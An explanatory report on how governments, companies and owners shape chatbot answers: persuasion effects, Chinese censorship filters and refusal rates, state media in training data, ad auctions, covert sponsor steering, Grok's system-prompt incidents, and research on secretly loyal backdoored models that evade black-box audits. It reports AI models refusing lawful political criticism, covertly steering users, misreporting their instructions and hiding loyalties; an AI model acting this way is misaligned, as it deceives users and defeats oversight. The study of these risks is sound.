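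Even a chatbot that states only true facts can mislead by leaving some out. Suppose a ministry wants support for a dam, and there are ten relevant facts of equal weight, five in favour and five against. A reader starts undecided, with odds of 1 to 1 that the dam is a good idea. Each favourable fact doubles the odds and each unfavourable one halves them. If she hears all ten, her odds are still 1 to 1. If the chatbot gives her only the five favourable ones, her odds rise to 32 to 1 (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2), and she is about 97% sure that the dam is a good idea.

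She mistakenly treats the five facts as a fair sample. If she knew the ministry had told the chatbot to support the dam, she could ask what it had left out. Fisher and colleagues found something similar in their budget task, where the liberal and conservative chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques but emphasised different considerations, such as fairness or public safety.

### From points to votes

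Even a large effect on each person a chatbot reaches becomes small when averaged across an electorate it mostly doesn't reach. If a chatbot reaches 10% of voters and moves each of them 3.9 points, the average across all voters moves by 0.10 × 3.9 = 0.39 points.

The assumptions behind this calculation favour the controller. It applies the result for likely Trump voters to everyone, although the chatbots moved Harris supporters less. Vargiu and Nai put the effect across all the American participants at around 2 to 3 points, which would give 0.2 to 0.3. The calculation also assumes that everyone reached has a full conversation about the election, and that voters who were not reached don't change their views. If the conversations took place a month before polling day and a third of the effect survived, 0.39 would shrink to 0.13.

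The number of votes that change also depends on how many people start near the middle of the preference scale, so the average shift alone is not enough to estimate it. On a scale where 100 means strong support for Trump, someone who moves from 90 to 86 will almost certainly still vote for him, but someone who moves from 52 to 48 may switch.

Lin and colleagues also asked whom people would vote for if the election were held that day. The pro-Harris chatbot raised her share by 2.1 percentage points and the pro-Trump chatbot raised his by 1.4. In an electorate of 10 million, a chatbot that reached a million voters and had the larger effect would win its candidate 21,000 votes. If all of those votes came from the rival, the gap between the candidates would change by 42,000, or 0.42% of the electorate. That could decide a very close election but not most others. Chatbots may also raise turnout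 among existing supporters, who said they were over two points more likely to vote after talking with a chatbot on their own side.

People may tell a researcher one thing minutes after a conversation and vote differently weeks later. When Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to act on their opinions about public policy, the chatbots made them more willing than the cards did to sign a petition, but not significantly more willing to donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. Voting takes more effort than signing a petition, and people do it in private, without the chatbot's arguments in front of them.

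A developer or government could reach far more than 10% of voters. If half the electorate had such a conversation, the same 3.9-point shift would average 1.95 points across the whole electorate.

### Outside the experiment

Hackenburg and colleagues describe attention as a critical bottleneck. Their participants stayed longer than they had to, but they had signed up for a paid study. Most people will not choose to spend nine minutes debating rail fares with a chatbot. This is a serious obstacle for a campaign that must persuade people to open its own chatbot, but it matters less to whoever controls a general-purpose assistant, because its users already come with questions. Fisher and colleagues' participants only asked for an explanation, and the one they received was slanted.

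Users can also leave a chatbot they distrust. Those who disagree with it are the most likely to leave, so a slanted chatbot could end up talking mainly to people who already share its view. It would lose the kind of users whose opinions Lin and colleagues' chatbots changed most. But users have to notice the slant before they can leave because of it, and nearly half of Fisher and colleagues' participants did not notice it. Users whose government permits only one chatbot cannot switch to another.

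During an election, voters also hear from rival campaigns, journalists and friends. If two chatbots with similar audiences argued for opposite candidates, their effects would partly cancel out. Whoever controls a chatbot has the most to gain on subjects that few others are discussing, such as an obscure regulation or a local ballot measure. The evidence from Massachusetts suggests that opinions on such subjects are also easier to change.

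The effect of repeated use is the hardest to predict. None of these experiments followed people who used the same slanted chatbot for months. Suppose a voter has one conversation a month, each moves her 3.9 points, and a third of that shift is left a month later. If the remainder keeps shrinking by two-thirds each month, the total levels off at just under 6 points. If the remainder is permanent, each conversation adds a lasting 1.3 points, and the total just after the twelfth is about 18. A single follow-up after a month cannot distinguish between these cases. Both assume that the twelfth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful once the user has heard the best arguments. But someone who has relied on an assistant for a year may trust it more than a volunteer trusts a chatbot she has just started using.

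## Censored and slanted answers

A government can control what chatbots tell people without running one itself. It can hold companies responsible for what their models write, and keep a model off the market until it passes a political test. China does both, and most research on censored chatbots concerns Chinese models.

### China's test before release

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". The measures also ban content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the country's image. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before launch.

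*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, describes the test. The company submits 2,000 questions covering political content and other risks, such as discrimination. The model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them, by refusing or by answering within state-approved limits. It may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered.

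The 5% limit is meant to stop companies from making their models refuse everything. But the companies probably write the harmless test questions themselves. If they choose only questions about recipes and rivers, a model can pass and still refuse harmless questions about elections.

A model that barely passed could give unacceptable responses to 200 of the 2,000 questions. Companies have good reason to add further controls, since the CAC can fine them or shut them down. According to press reports cited by Ball and Hackemann, Chinese engineers begin by removing problematic text from the training data. The Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. For post-training, the CAC reportedly expects companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism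 of the Party.

Enforcement continues after launch. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu quote the regulator's account of a 2025 campaign in which the developer BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and two other companies improved the software that blocks sensitive content.

### Answers that vanish from the screen

Journalists saw a Yi-large answer turn into a refusal, and researchers have found similar cases. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested five Chinese services in March 2025 for *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a study for the NDSS 2026 security conference. They asked 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each. They also decrypted the traffic between their browser and the companies' servers, which let them read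 text that did not stay on the screen.

Researchers found filters at three points. A service can reject the question at once, stop around the time of a web search, or cut off the answer while the model is writing it. When the researchers asked Qwen "Who is the leader of China?", the server sent an answer naming Xi Jinping, and the page then replaced it with a warning about inappropriate content. The answer contained no criticism, so Xi's name alone may have triggered the filter.

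| Service | Questions blocked at least once (of 240) | Most common point of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 (78%) | Answer |
| Kimi | 117 (49%) | Answer |
| DeepSeek | 88 (37%) | Answer |
| Qwen | 62 (26%) | Question |
| Doubao | 14 (6%) | Question |

These figures cover only the filters, not refusals by the models themselves, so Doubao's low count does not mean that it answered freely.

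In Chinese, every service except Baidu-Chat rejected the question "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" before the model began to answer. The same services also rejected a question about "May 35th", which people write instead of 4 June, the date of the massacre, to evade keyword filters. Filters on questions were highly consistent because they check the same text each time, but filters on answers were less so because the model words each answer differently. By the researchers' count, 349 queries had an answer blocked at least once, but only 29 of them were blocked in all five runs. A user whose answer is blocked may therefore get one by asking again.

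Some filters are hard to recognise. Doubao sometimes stopped partway through an answer and added "Sorry, I can't answer your question", which looks like the model's own words. DeepSeek rejected questions without any warning that a filter was involved.

Ablove and colleagues argue that Chinese companies need these filters because training is too unreliable to satisfy a strict regulator. No developer can remove every forbidden fact from its training text, and a model's answer to a harmless question may touch on a forbidden subject.

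### Refusals, short answers and false ones

Pan and Xu's study, published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026, is the most detailed comparison of what Chinese and other models leave out. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawing on Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events censored on social media. They put the questions to four Chinese models and five American ones. They held 100 separate conversations with nearly every model, asking the questions in random order, and got about 14,500 answers from each.

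When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even after Pan and Xu left out the refusals.

Users may find a false answer harder to notice than a refusal, which at least shows that something is missing. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it failed to convey the key facts. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were in the same range as the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. Another explained internet censorship without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign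 websites. Some false answers may be ordinary mistakes by models that had little training data on the subject.

Pan and Xu also considered explanations other than regulation. Every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. If the models had only absorbed censorship from Chinese text, their refusals should have largely disappeared in English. The gap between Chinese and American models also narrowed sharply on 30 less sensitive questions, whereas weaker technology or different customers should affect all subjects alike. The version of ChatGLM tested, which refused least among the Chinese models, was released before the 2023 rules took effect.

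These results fit the view that companies censor their models to comply with the law, but Pan and Xu warn that their design cannot prove it. They compared existing models at particular times and could not observe the same model with and without regulation. Thousands of answers allow a precise estimate of each model's refusal rate, but the study covered only four Chinese models, and only one, ChatGLM, predated the rules. ChatGLM also came out of a university, which may explain its openness.

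All nine models are now old, so their figures should not be used to describe the chatbots people use today. Seven date from 2023, and the newest two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, come from Pan and Xu's second round of tests in 2025.

### What newer Chinese models do

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested more recent models, including Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They asked the models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government. The Chinese models refused 86% of requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 29% of those set in an invented place. Kimi offered a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it directed the user to official channels.

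General caution cannot explain that difference, because the requests were otherwise identical. But this design does not show whether the law, the training text or a company's own choice caused the difference.

The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion. They refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, but 42% of requests that only criticised it. Earlier research on Chinese social media had found that censors often tolerated criticism and concentrated on posts that could bring people together. The models follow the same pattern but block much more criticism. Three of the four Chinese models nearly always classified the two kinds of request correctly when asked, so the excess refusals were not due to confusion.

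In Chinese, the models evaded 23% of political requests without actually refusing them, compared with 2% in English. A test that counts only refusals would miss most of these evasions. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) calls outright refusal "hard" censorship and evasion "soft" censorship.

CEIAS looked for slant in answers to questions that had nothing to do with China. In April 2026 it asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia but soon turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On the ten most sensitive topics, material about China displaced much or all of the answer in 24% of cases in English and 59% in Mandarin. GLM-5's rate was 8% in English and 62% in Mandarin, while Qwen 3.5's was about 14% in both.

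These rates are less certain than Liu and colleagues' results. CEIAS asked each question once in each language and had Claude score the answers. It also reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosting companies, some of which may add their own instructions.

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested models by having them write social media posts based on 50 harmless political facts and 50 well-documented facts that reflect badly on China. The table shows how often each model wrote a post that kept the claim intact.

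| Model | Harmless facts | Facts critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% |

Kimi's developer, Moonshot, used a filter to block 55 of the 200 prompts about China before the model could respond. GLM 5.2 looks almost uncensored, but Quelle and colleagues tested it only in English. CEIAS's results for the earlier GLM-5 suggest that the results might have been very different in Mandarin. The variation between models also shows that companies subject to the same rules can make quite different products.

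Running a model privately avoids its developer's filters but not the effects of its training. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites research in which DeepSeek's R1 still censored its answers when researchers ran it themselves. The censorship also passed to models distilled from R1, which are trained on its answers. In another study, cited by CEIAS, DeepSeek's written reasoning included sensitive facts that its final answers left out, so the model had evidently learned them.

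The slant can also affect answers on subjects such as health. *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that when asked about the Chinese government's past public health failures, DeepSeek replied that it was important to "focus on the positive achievements".

### How state media reaches American models

A government's control of the press can also influence models whose developers never agreed to censor anything. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how this happens in China. The Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department scripts news articles, which newspapers print and websites copy. Programs that gather training text from the web collect these copies, but they can't collect criticism that censors have deleted. State outlets also tend to be free to read, whereas many independent newspapers charge.

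In CulturaX, a large public collection of training text, 3.1 million Chinese documents shared long passages with state-coordinated news. That was 1.64% of the Chinese documents, but about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that excluded those sites would still keep most of the matching documents.

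The companies do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models could complete 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media. Given the first ten words of each phrase, the models completed 3% to 10% of them, which suggests that their training data included these phrases.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers trained copies of Llama 2, an open-weight American model, on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Ordinary Chinese web text had a weaker effect, so training on more Chinese does not fully explain the change. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model's answer to whether China was an autocracy changed from yes to no.

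The researchers then put the same political questions to American chatbots in Chinese and English. Another model compared the answers and judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 88% of the time for Claude Opus, 84% for GPT-4o, 73% for GPT-3.5 and 69% for Claude Sonnet. Human judges, who did not know which answer was which, also tended to find GPT-3.5's Chinese answers more favourable. On questions not about China, they chose the Chinese and English answers about equally often.

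These percentages show only how often one answer was more favourable than the other, so both could be critical of Beijing. The models are also old, but Waight and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer ones and again found more favourable answers in Chinese. Across 37 countries with a language spoken mainly there, models' answers were also more favourable to governments in the local language where the press was less free. This correlation cannot show that state media caused the difference.

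A government can have this influence without targeting AI companies, and Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has probably been unintentional. But now that governments know about it, they have a reason to publish more text for models to learn from.

### Borrowed speech laws

American models also refuse to write some criticism of foreign rulers. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* in 2026. For it, researchers in Australia asked ten models to write political criticism of five countries that punish such criticism and five that allow it. The models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of the others.

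Models varied widely around this average. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for critical material. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, it usually cited in its reasoning local criminal laws that did not apply to a user in Australia, including laws against insulting a monarch.

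The study does not explain why this happens. Nicolas Suzor wrote about the results for the Board. According to DCN, a network of digital rights scholars, the possible causes he suggests include biased training data, unforeseen interactions between safety measures, and companies' failure to check. Refusals might also be meant to protect users who could be arrested, but that makes little sense when the user is abroad. The Grok and Gemini Flash results suggest that developers can avoid these refusals.

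Ball and Hackemann suggest that one country's restrictions could spread for commercial reasons. A company that wants access to a large market must follow that market's rules, and may apply them everywhere to avoid the cost of maintaining separate models. The most restrictive government would then set limits for users who neither voted for it nor live under its laws.

### Demands by elected governments

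Elected governments also try to influence chatbots' answers. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that distorts answers. A supplier can meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results.

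Supporters can point to real failures. In 2024 Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, even the supposedly neutral chatbot shifted people's views in a liberal direction on some subjects. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* found that a model's region of origin influences its political judgements, so an American developer's choices are no more neutral than a Chinese developer's. A government is also entitled to decide what it buys with public money. If an agency uses a chatbot to advise the public, citizens have a strong interest in getting answers free of a company's politics.

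Critics object that the order replaces a company's politics with the government's. Someone must decide what counts as neutral, and the order already defines one set of ideas as a distortion. A company unsure what the order requires may remove more than it has to, much as Chinese models refuse more than Chinese censors traditionally did. It may also sell everyone the version it built for the government. Ball and Hackemann count the administration's pressure on companies to remove instructions about diversity as an attempt to steer models politically.

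The disclosure requirement is easier to defend than the list of suspect ideas, because disclosure can expose a slant in any direction. The order is much weaker than China's rules. An American company can turn down a federal contract and keep selling its chatbot to the public, while a Chinese company that fails to register cannot legally launch one.

A more recent American proposal is not limited to government purchases. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a policy statement about companies that secretly train models to answer factual questions with "ideologically motivated distortions". A company that advertised a neutral chatbot and secretly slanted it would be deceiving its customers. But the commission would have to decide which answers were distorted, and its view might change with each administration. In *Chilling Political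 Dissent*, Calvert (2026) considers the commission's premise speculative but sees a real problem in the refusals that the Oversight Board found.

Other governments have objected to answers about their own leaders. In March 2024, shortly after Gemini answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, India told companies to get its permission before releasing untested models. It dropped the permission requirement two weeks later. In July 2025, a Turkish court blocked posts in which Grok insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. A government's claim to be correcting bias is less plausible when it objects to answers about itself.

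### Alignment methods as tools for censors

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Ball and Hackemann argue that its methods serve whoever controls the model, whatever their values. To stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb, a developer can collect dangerous requests and train the model to refuse them. If the developer collects questions about Tiananmen Square instead, the same procedure produces a censored model. Research that makes refusals harder to evade helps the developer in both cases.

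For now, many refusals are easy to evade. In preliminary tests by Liu and colleagues, automated rewording overcame about three-quarters of the Chinese models' initial refusals in English. Ball and Hackemann discuss a libertarian view that such tricks safeguard freedom, as VPNs do by letting people get around internet censorship. A method that reliably stopped terrorists from rewording their requests would probably stop dissidents too.

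The best reply is that stopping alignment research would hurt everyone else more than censors, who can manage without it. China blocks foreign chatbots, and Ablove and colleagues found that Chinese services still rely heavily on older kinds of filter. If alignment research stopped, those filters would remain, and developers would have fewer ways to keep models from helping criminals or encouraging a suicidal user. Ball and Hackemann accept this and do not want the research to stop.

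The reply is more convincing for blocked answers than for slanted ones. A filter that deletes an answer often leaves a visible gap, but a well-trained model can leave out the same information in a fluent answer. Better training could also make censorship more precise. Today's Chinese models refuse so many requests for harmless criticism that users easily notice the censorship. A model that refused only requests to organise a protest, and answered everything else well, would serve a censor better and give most users no reason to distrust it.

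## Chatbots that serve an undisclosed interest

China publishes the rules its chatbots must follow, so users can at least find out that a Chinese assistant answers to the state. People get less warning when an assistant that seems to work for them also favours an advertiser, its owner or a government. Someone can put such a preference into the material the chatbot retrieves, into the system prompt, or into the model itself. Each usually takes more work to install than the one before and is harder for outsiders to find.

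### How advertisements enter a conversation

A company can show an advertisement beside a chatbot's answer, put sponsors' products first among the results the chatbot retrieves, or instruct the model to recommend them. ChatGPT's advertisements, which OpenAI began testing in the United States in February 2026, appear separately from the answer. By October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

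EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how OpenAI picks an advertisement. One system writes the answer, while another turns the conversation into search queries to find matching advertisements. A language model also reads the chat and suggests candidates. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that the candidates compete in an auction that considers relevance as well as price.

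In the standard form of such an auction, the seller multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose someone asks for a recipe. A bank bids $5 per click with a relevance of 0.2, for a total score of 1.0. A meal-kit company bids $3 with a relevance of 0.9, for a total of 2.7. The meal-kit company wins and pays about $1.11 per click, because 1.11 × 0.9 is roughly the bank's score of 1.0.

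OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it will always label them and keep them visually separate. It does not show advertisements to users it believes are under 18, or near sensitive topics such as health and politics. Users can ask why they are seeing a particular advertisement, and those on the Free plan can opt out of all advertisements in exchange for fewer messages a day.

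Running the two systems separately makes the promise about answers more believable, since the model that writes the answer does not need to see the advertisement. But outsiders still have to trust OpenAI to keep it. They could compare answers on the Free plan with answers on a paid plan without advertisements, but a difference might only mean that the plans use different models. The promise also leaves an indirect incentive, because a company that earns money from clicks would gain if its chatbot turned more conversations towards shopping, even if advertisers influenced none of the answers.

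An OpenAI executive told reporters that advertisements "do not influence the core organic model", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). Some of the company's newer products fall outside that model. In September 2026 it began testing Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as business-sponsored chatbots that people can talk to after clicking an advertisement. The sponsor is disclosed, but users move within one app from an assistant that OpenAI calls unbiased to one that a business pays for. OpenAI also plans to let businesses interact with users "in more native ways", according to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

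OpenAI's advertising rules cover only its own service. A shop that pays to use an AI model can tell it to promote whatever earns the shop the most.

### Whether shoppers notice the steering

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot favours a sponsor. In the study, 2,012 American e-book readers each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495. Software had randomly marked one book in five as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked with one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

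Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. The detection score in the table is the share of the books each participant named that were sponsored, averaged across participants. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Form of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
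| Chatbot that lists sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Changing the order of the retrieved results had little effect, and the small difference between the chatbot and the search page could be due to chance. The share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the model was told to persuade them. All five models were about equally persuasive, so a shop could use almost any leading model for this.

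The chatbots worked mainly by making unsponsored books sound worse. They hedged about these books or described them flatly, and these two habits had the strongest link with people's choices. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Outright false claims were rare, so a shopper who checked every statement would have found little to object to.

The labels' failure is the most important result for regulators, who often rely on disclosure. Labels and a warning reduced the share of people choosing sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the chatbot's arguments. ChatGPT's advertisements sit outside the answer and the model does not promote them, so this result is not evidence that ChatGPT's labels fail. But it suggests that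 a label would be a weak safeguard if a company let sponsors influence the answer itself.

A company also cannot rely on user satisfaction to show that it is not steering people. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust. But in the experiment, people who used any of the chatbots were more satisfied than those who used the search page, even when the chatbot was steering them.

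The experiment may overstate how well steering works on people spending their own money. Participants were choosing a free book, and the researchers had asked them not to look for information elsewhere. About two-thirds took a dollar when offered it instead of the book. People who had talked with a persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as the others, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign of genuine conviction. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse than the rest. Real sponsors might pay most to promote products that would not sell on their merits, and buyers might regret those more.

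### Hidden aims in everyday advice

A hidden aim can also affect conversations outside shopping. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, asked 1,035 people in Britain and the United States to discuss an ordinary question about a subject such as money, health, privacy, work or relationships with GPT-4o. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

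Some of the chatbots had instructions to serve their operator at the user's expense. Depending on the question, they encouraged people to rely on the chatbot emotionally, overwork, reveal unnecessary personal details, spend money on sponsored options or adopt a particular worldview. Others had a hidden aim meant to benefit the user, such as encouraging them to rest or seek support from friends. A control group talked with a version that had no hidden aim.

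The chatbots with harmful aims moved people's beliefs by about ten points in the intended direction. Those with beneficial aims had no clear effect, and the control group's beliefs barely changed. Shen and colleagues point out that most people may already have agreed that rest and friends are good for them, which left the helpful chatbots little room to change their minds. The difference therefore does not mean that people are naturally more open to bad advice.

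Giving the chatbot a profile of the user's personality and values did not make it measurably more persuasive, which is consistent with the results of the political experiments. Shen and colleagues also cite research in which chatbots given only a hidden aim pushed people towards harmful financial and emotional choices almost as effectively as chatbots given explicit psychological tactics.

The study's main text does not report how many people noticed the hidden aim, but it shows how hard such conversations would be to detect with software. Existing methods of detecting manipulative language correlated poorly with how far people's beliefs had moved. Language models that read the transcripts did better. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the real changes, so they explained about a fifth of the variation (0.46² ≈ 0.21). A monitor of this quality would need access to people's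 private chats. It could pick out conversations for closer study but could not prove that any one user had been a victim.

### The instruction behind Grok's "white genocide" replies

For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on X, including in answer to many unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. The claim that white South Africans face genocide is false, but Musk, who was born in South Africa, had accused the country's leaders of "openly pushing for" it.

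xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which the company said violated its policies and values. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI said that someone had got around its process for reviewing changes to the prompt. It promised stricter reviews, a monitoring team on duty around the clock and publication of Grok's system prompts. It has kept that last promise.

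xAI's statement is itself good evidence of intent, because an instruction to give a particular answer on a particular subject does not write itself. Somebody wanted Grok to do this, even if they did not want it to happen under a baseball question. The public evidence does not show who that was, or whether anyone senior had asked for it. The match with Musk's opinions is suggestive, but an employee acting on Musk's orders, one hoping to please him and one trying to embarrass him could all have written the same line.

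Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff responsible. The company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Blaming an unnamed employee twice could mean that xAI's controls were weak or that the explanation was convenient. Either way, one person could secretly change what Grok told everyone who used it on X.

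Grok's own account is poor evidence. SpaceDaily reported that Grok told one user it had been "instructed by my creators at xAI" to address the topic. According to eWeek, it later told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote such ideas. The first answer may have been accurate, since a model has access to its current system prompt. But if xAI had removed the instruction before CNBC asked, Grok no longer had access to it, and chatbots often produce plausible answers when they lack information.

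An offensive answer also does not prove that someone ordered it. In July, Grok praised Hitler, apparently as a side effect of prompt edits. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quotes Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, as saying that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts". In the May case, xAI admitted that the instruction existed, so investigators do not have to infer it from the answers.

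### Grok's searches for Musk's opinions

In July 2025 a newer version, Grok 4, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour but called it unintended. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* paraphrases xAI as saying that the behaviour emerged from information the model had about its own origins. On this account, Grok 4 used Musk's opinions as a guide to its own because that information included the fact that his company made it.

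The explanation is plausible. Nobody has produced an instruction telling Grok 4 to consult Musk, and xAI's later instruction against relying on Musk's beliefs looks like an attempt to fix a fault. But the same behaviour could result from post-training that rewarded answers Musk liked, and Musk had publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked. Only xAI has the training records that could help distinguish these explanations.

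Intent matters for deciding whether xAI did something wrong, but it matters less to the person who asked the question. She thought she was getting the chatbot's assessment of the evidence, but it had first checked what the company's owner thought. Grok 4's preference showed in what it searched for, which made it easier to find than a preference that only affected the wording of an answer.

### Loyalties trained into a model

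Deliberately training a model to favour someone in secret would be more serious than either Grok incident. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026) call this a secret loyalty. A model has one when somebody has intentionally made it advance a particular actor's interests without telling the people who deploy, audit or use it. The beneficiary, which they call the "principal", could be a foreign state, a company or an executive at the developer.

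The definition excludes much of what people in this field worry about. A published rule that a chatbot must favour its maker's products creates a loyalty, but not a secret one, and customers or regulators can object to it. If xAI's explanation is true, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty either, because nobody intended the behaviour. Political bias counts only if someone planted it to benefit a particular actor.

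Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is how widely the loyalty is active, from one narrow trigger to every conversation. Action breadth is how varied the model's actions are, from a single act fixed in advance to whatever the model judges would help the principal. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| | One fixed action | Actions the model chooses itself |
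|---|---|---|
| **Active in rare circumstances** | Recommends one supplier when a certain ministry asks about a contract | Helps one candidate in whatever way it can, but only during an election |
| **Active in every conversation** | Repeats the same false claim about a rival whenever the subject allows | Looks for any chance to help a general gain power |

A loyalty that is active everywhere gives outsiders many chances to notice it. Grok's replies in May 2025 were a crude example, because the instruction affected so many unrelated conversations that users spotted it within hours. A loyalty with a narrow trigger is harder to find but can do less. A principal would gain the most power from a model that constantly looks for opportunities and uses its own judgement about how to take them. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* expresses most concern about the broader kinds, which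 researchers have explored least.

So far, researchers have built only narrow secret loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5 to behave like an ordinary assistant except under narrow conditions, when they were to encourage harmful acts in favour of a particular politician. Tests that examine only a model's answers can miss such a loyalty. Kwon and colleagues consider it an open question whether current methods could produce broader kinds.

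Nobody has publicly confirmed a secret loyalty in a chatbot that people use. The closest case Kwon and colleagues offer is Grok 4, and they leave open whether it was deliberate. The lack of confirmed cases is somewhat reassuring, but less than it would be if secret loyalties were easy to see.

Secret loyalties may not become common, partly because an owner can change a system prompt far more easily than train a loyalty into a model. Secret training at a large developer would probably also require several colleagues to keep quiet. However, a system prompt affects only one service, and employees can read or leak it. A trained loyalty would be present in every copy of the model, including one that a ministry runs itself with its own prompts. It could therefore appeal to someone targeting an institution rather than the general public.

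Such institutions already depend on these models. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* notes that the models serve military personnel on classified networks, support targeting decisions, write large amounts of code and help to develop their own successors. According to *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties*, researchers at Forethought, a research organisation, had earlier argued that secret loyalties could enable a coup. A model loyal to the person giving an illegal order would obey it, while a soldier could refuse. This argument depends on armed forces relying heavily on a model whose loyalty they have failed to check, so it applies more to future systems than to today's chatbots.

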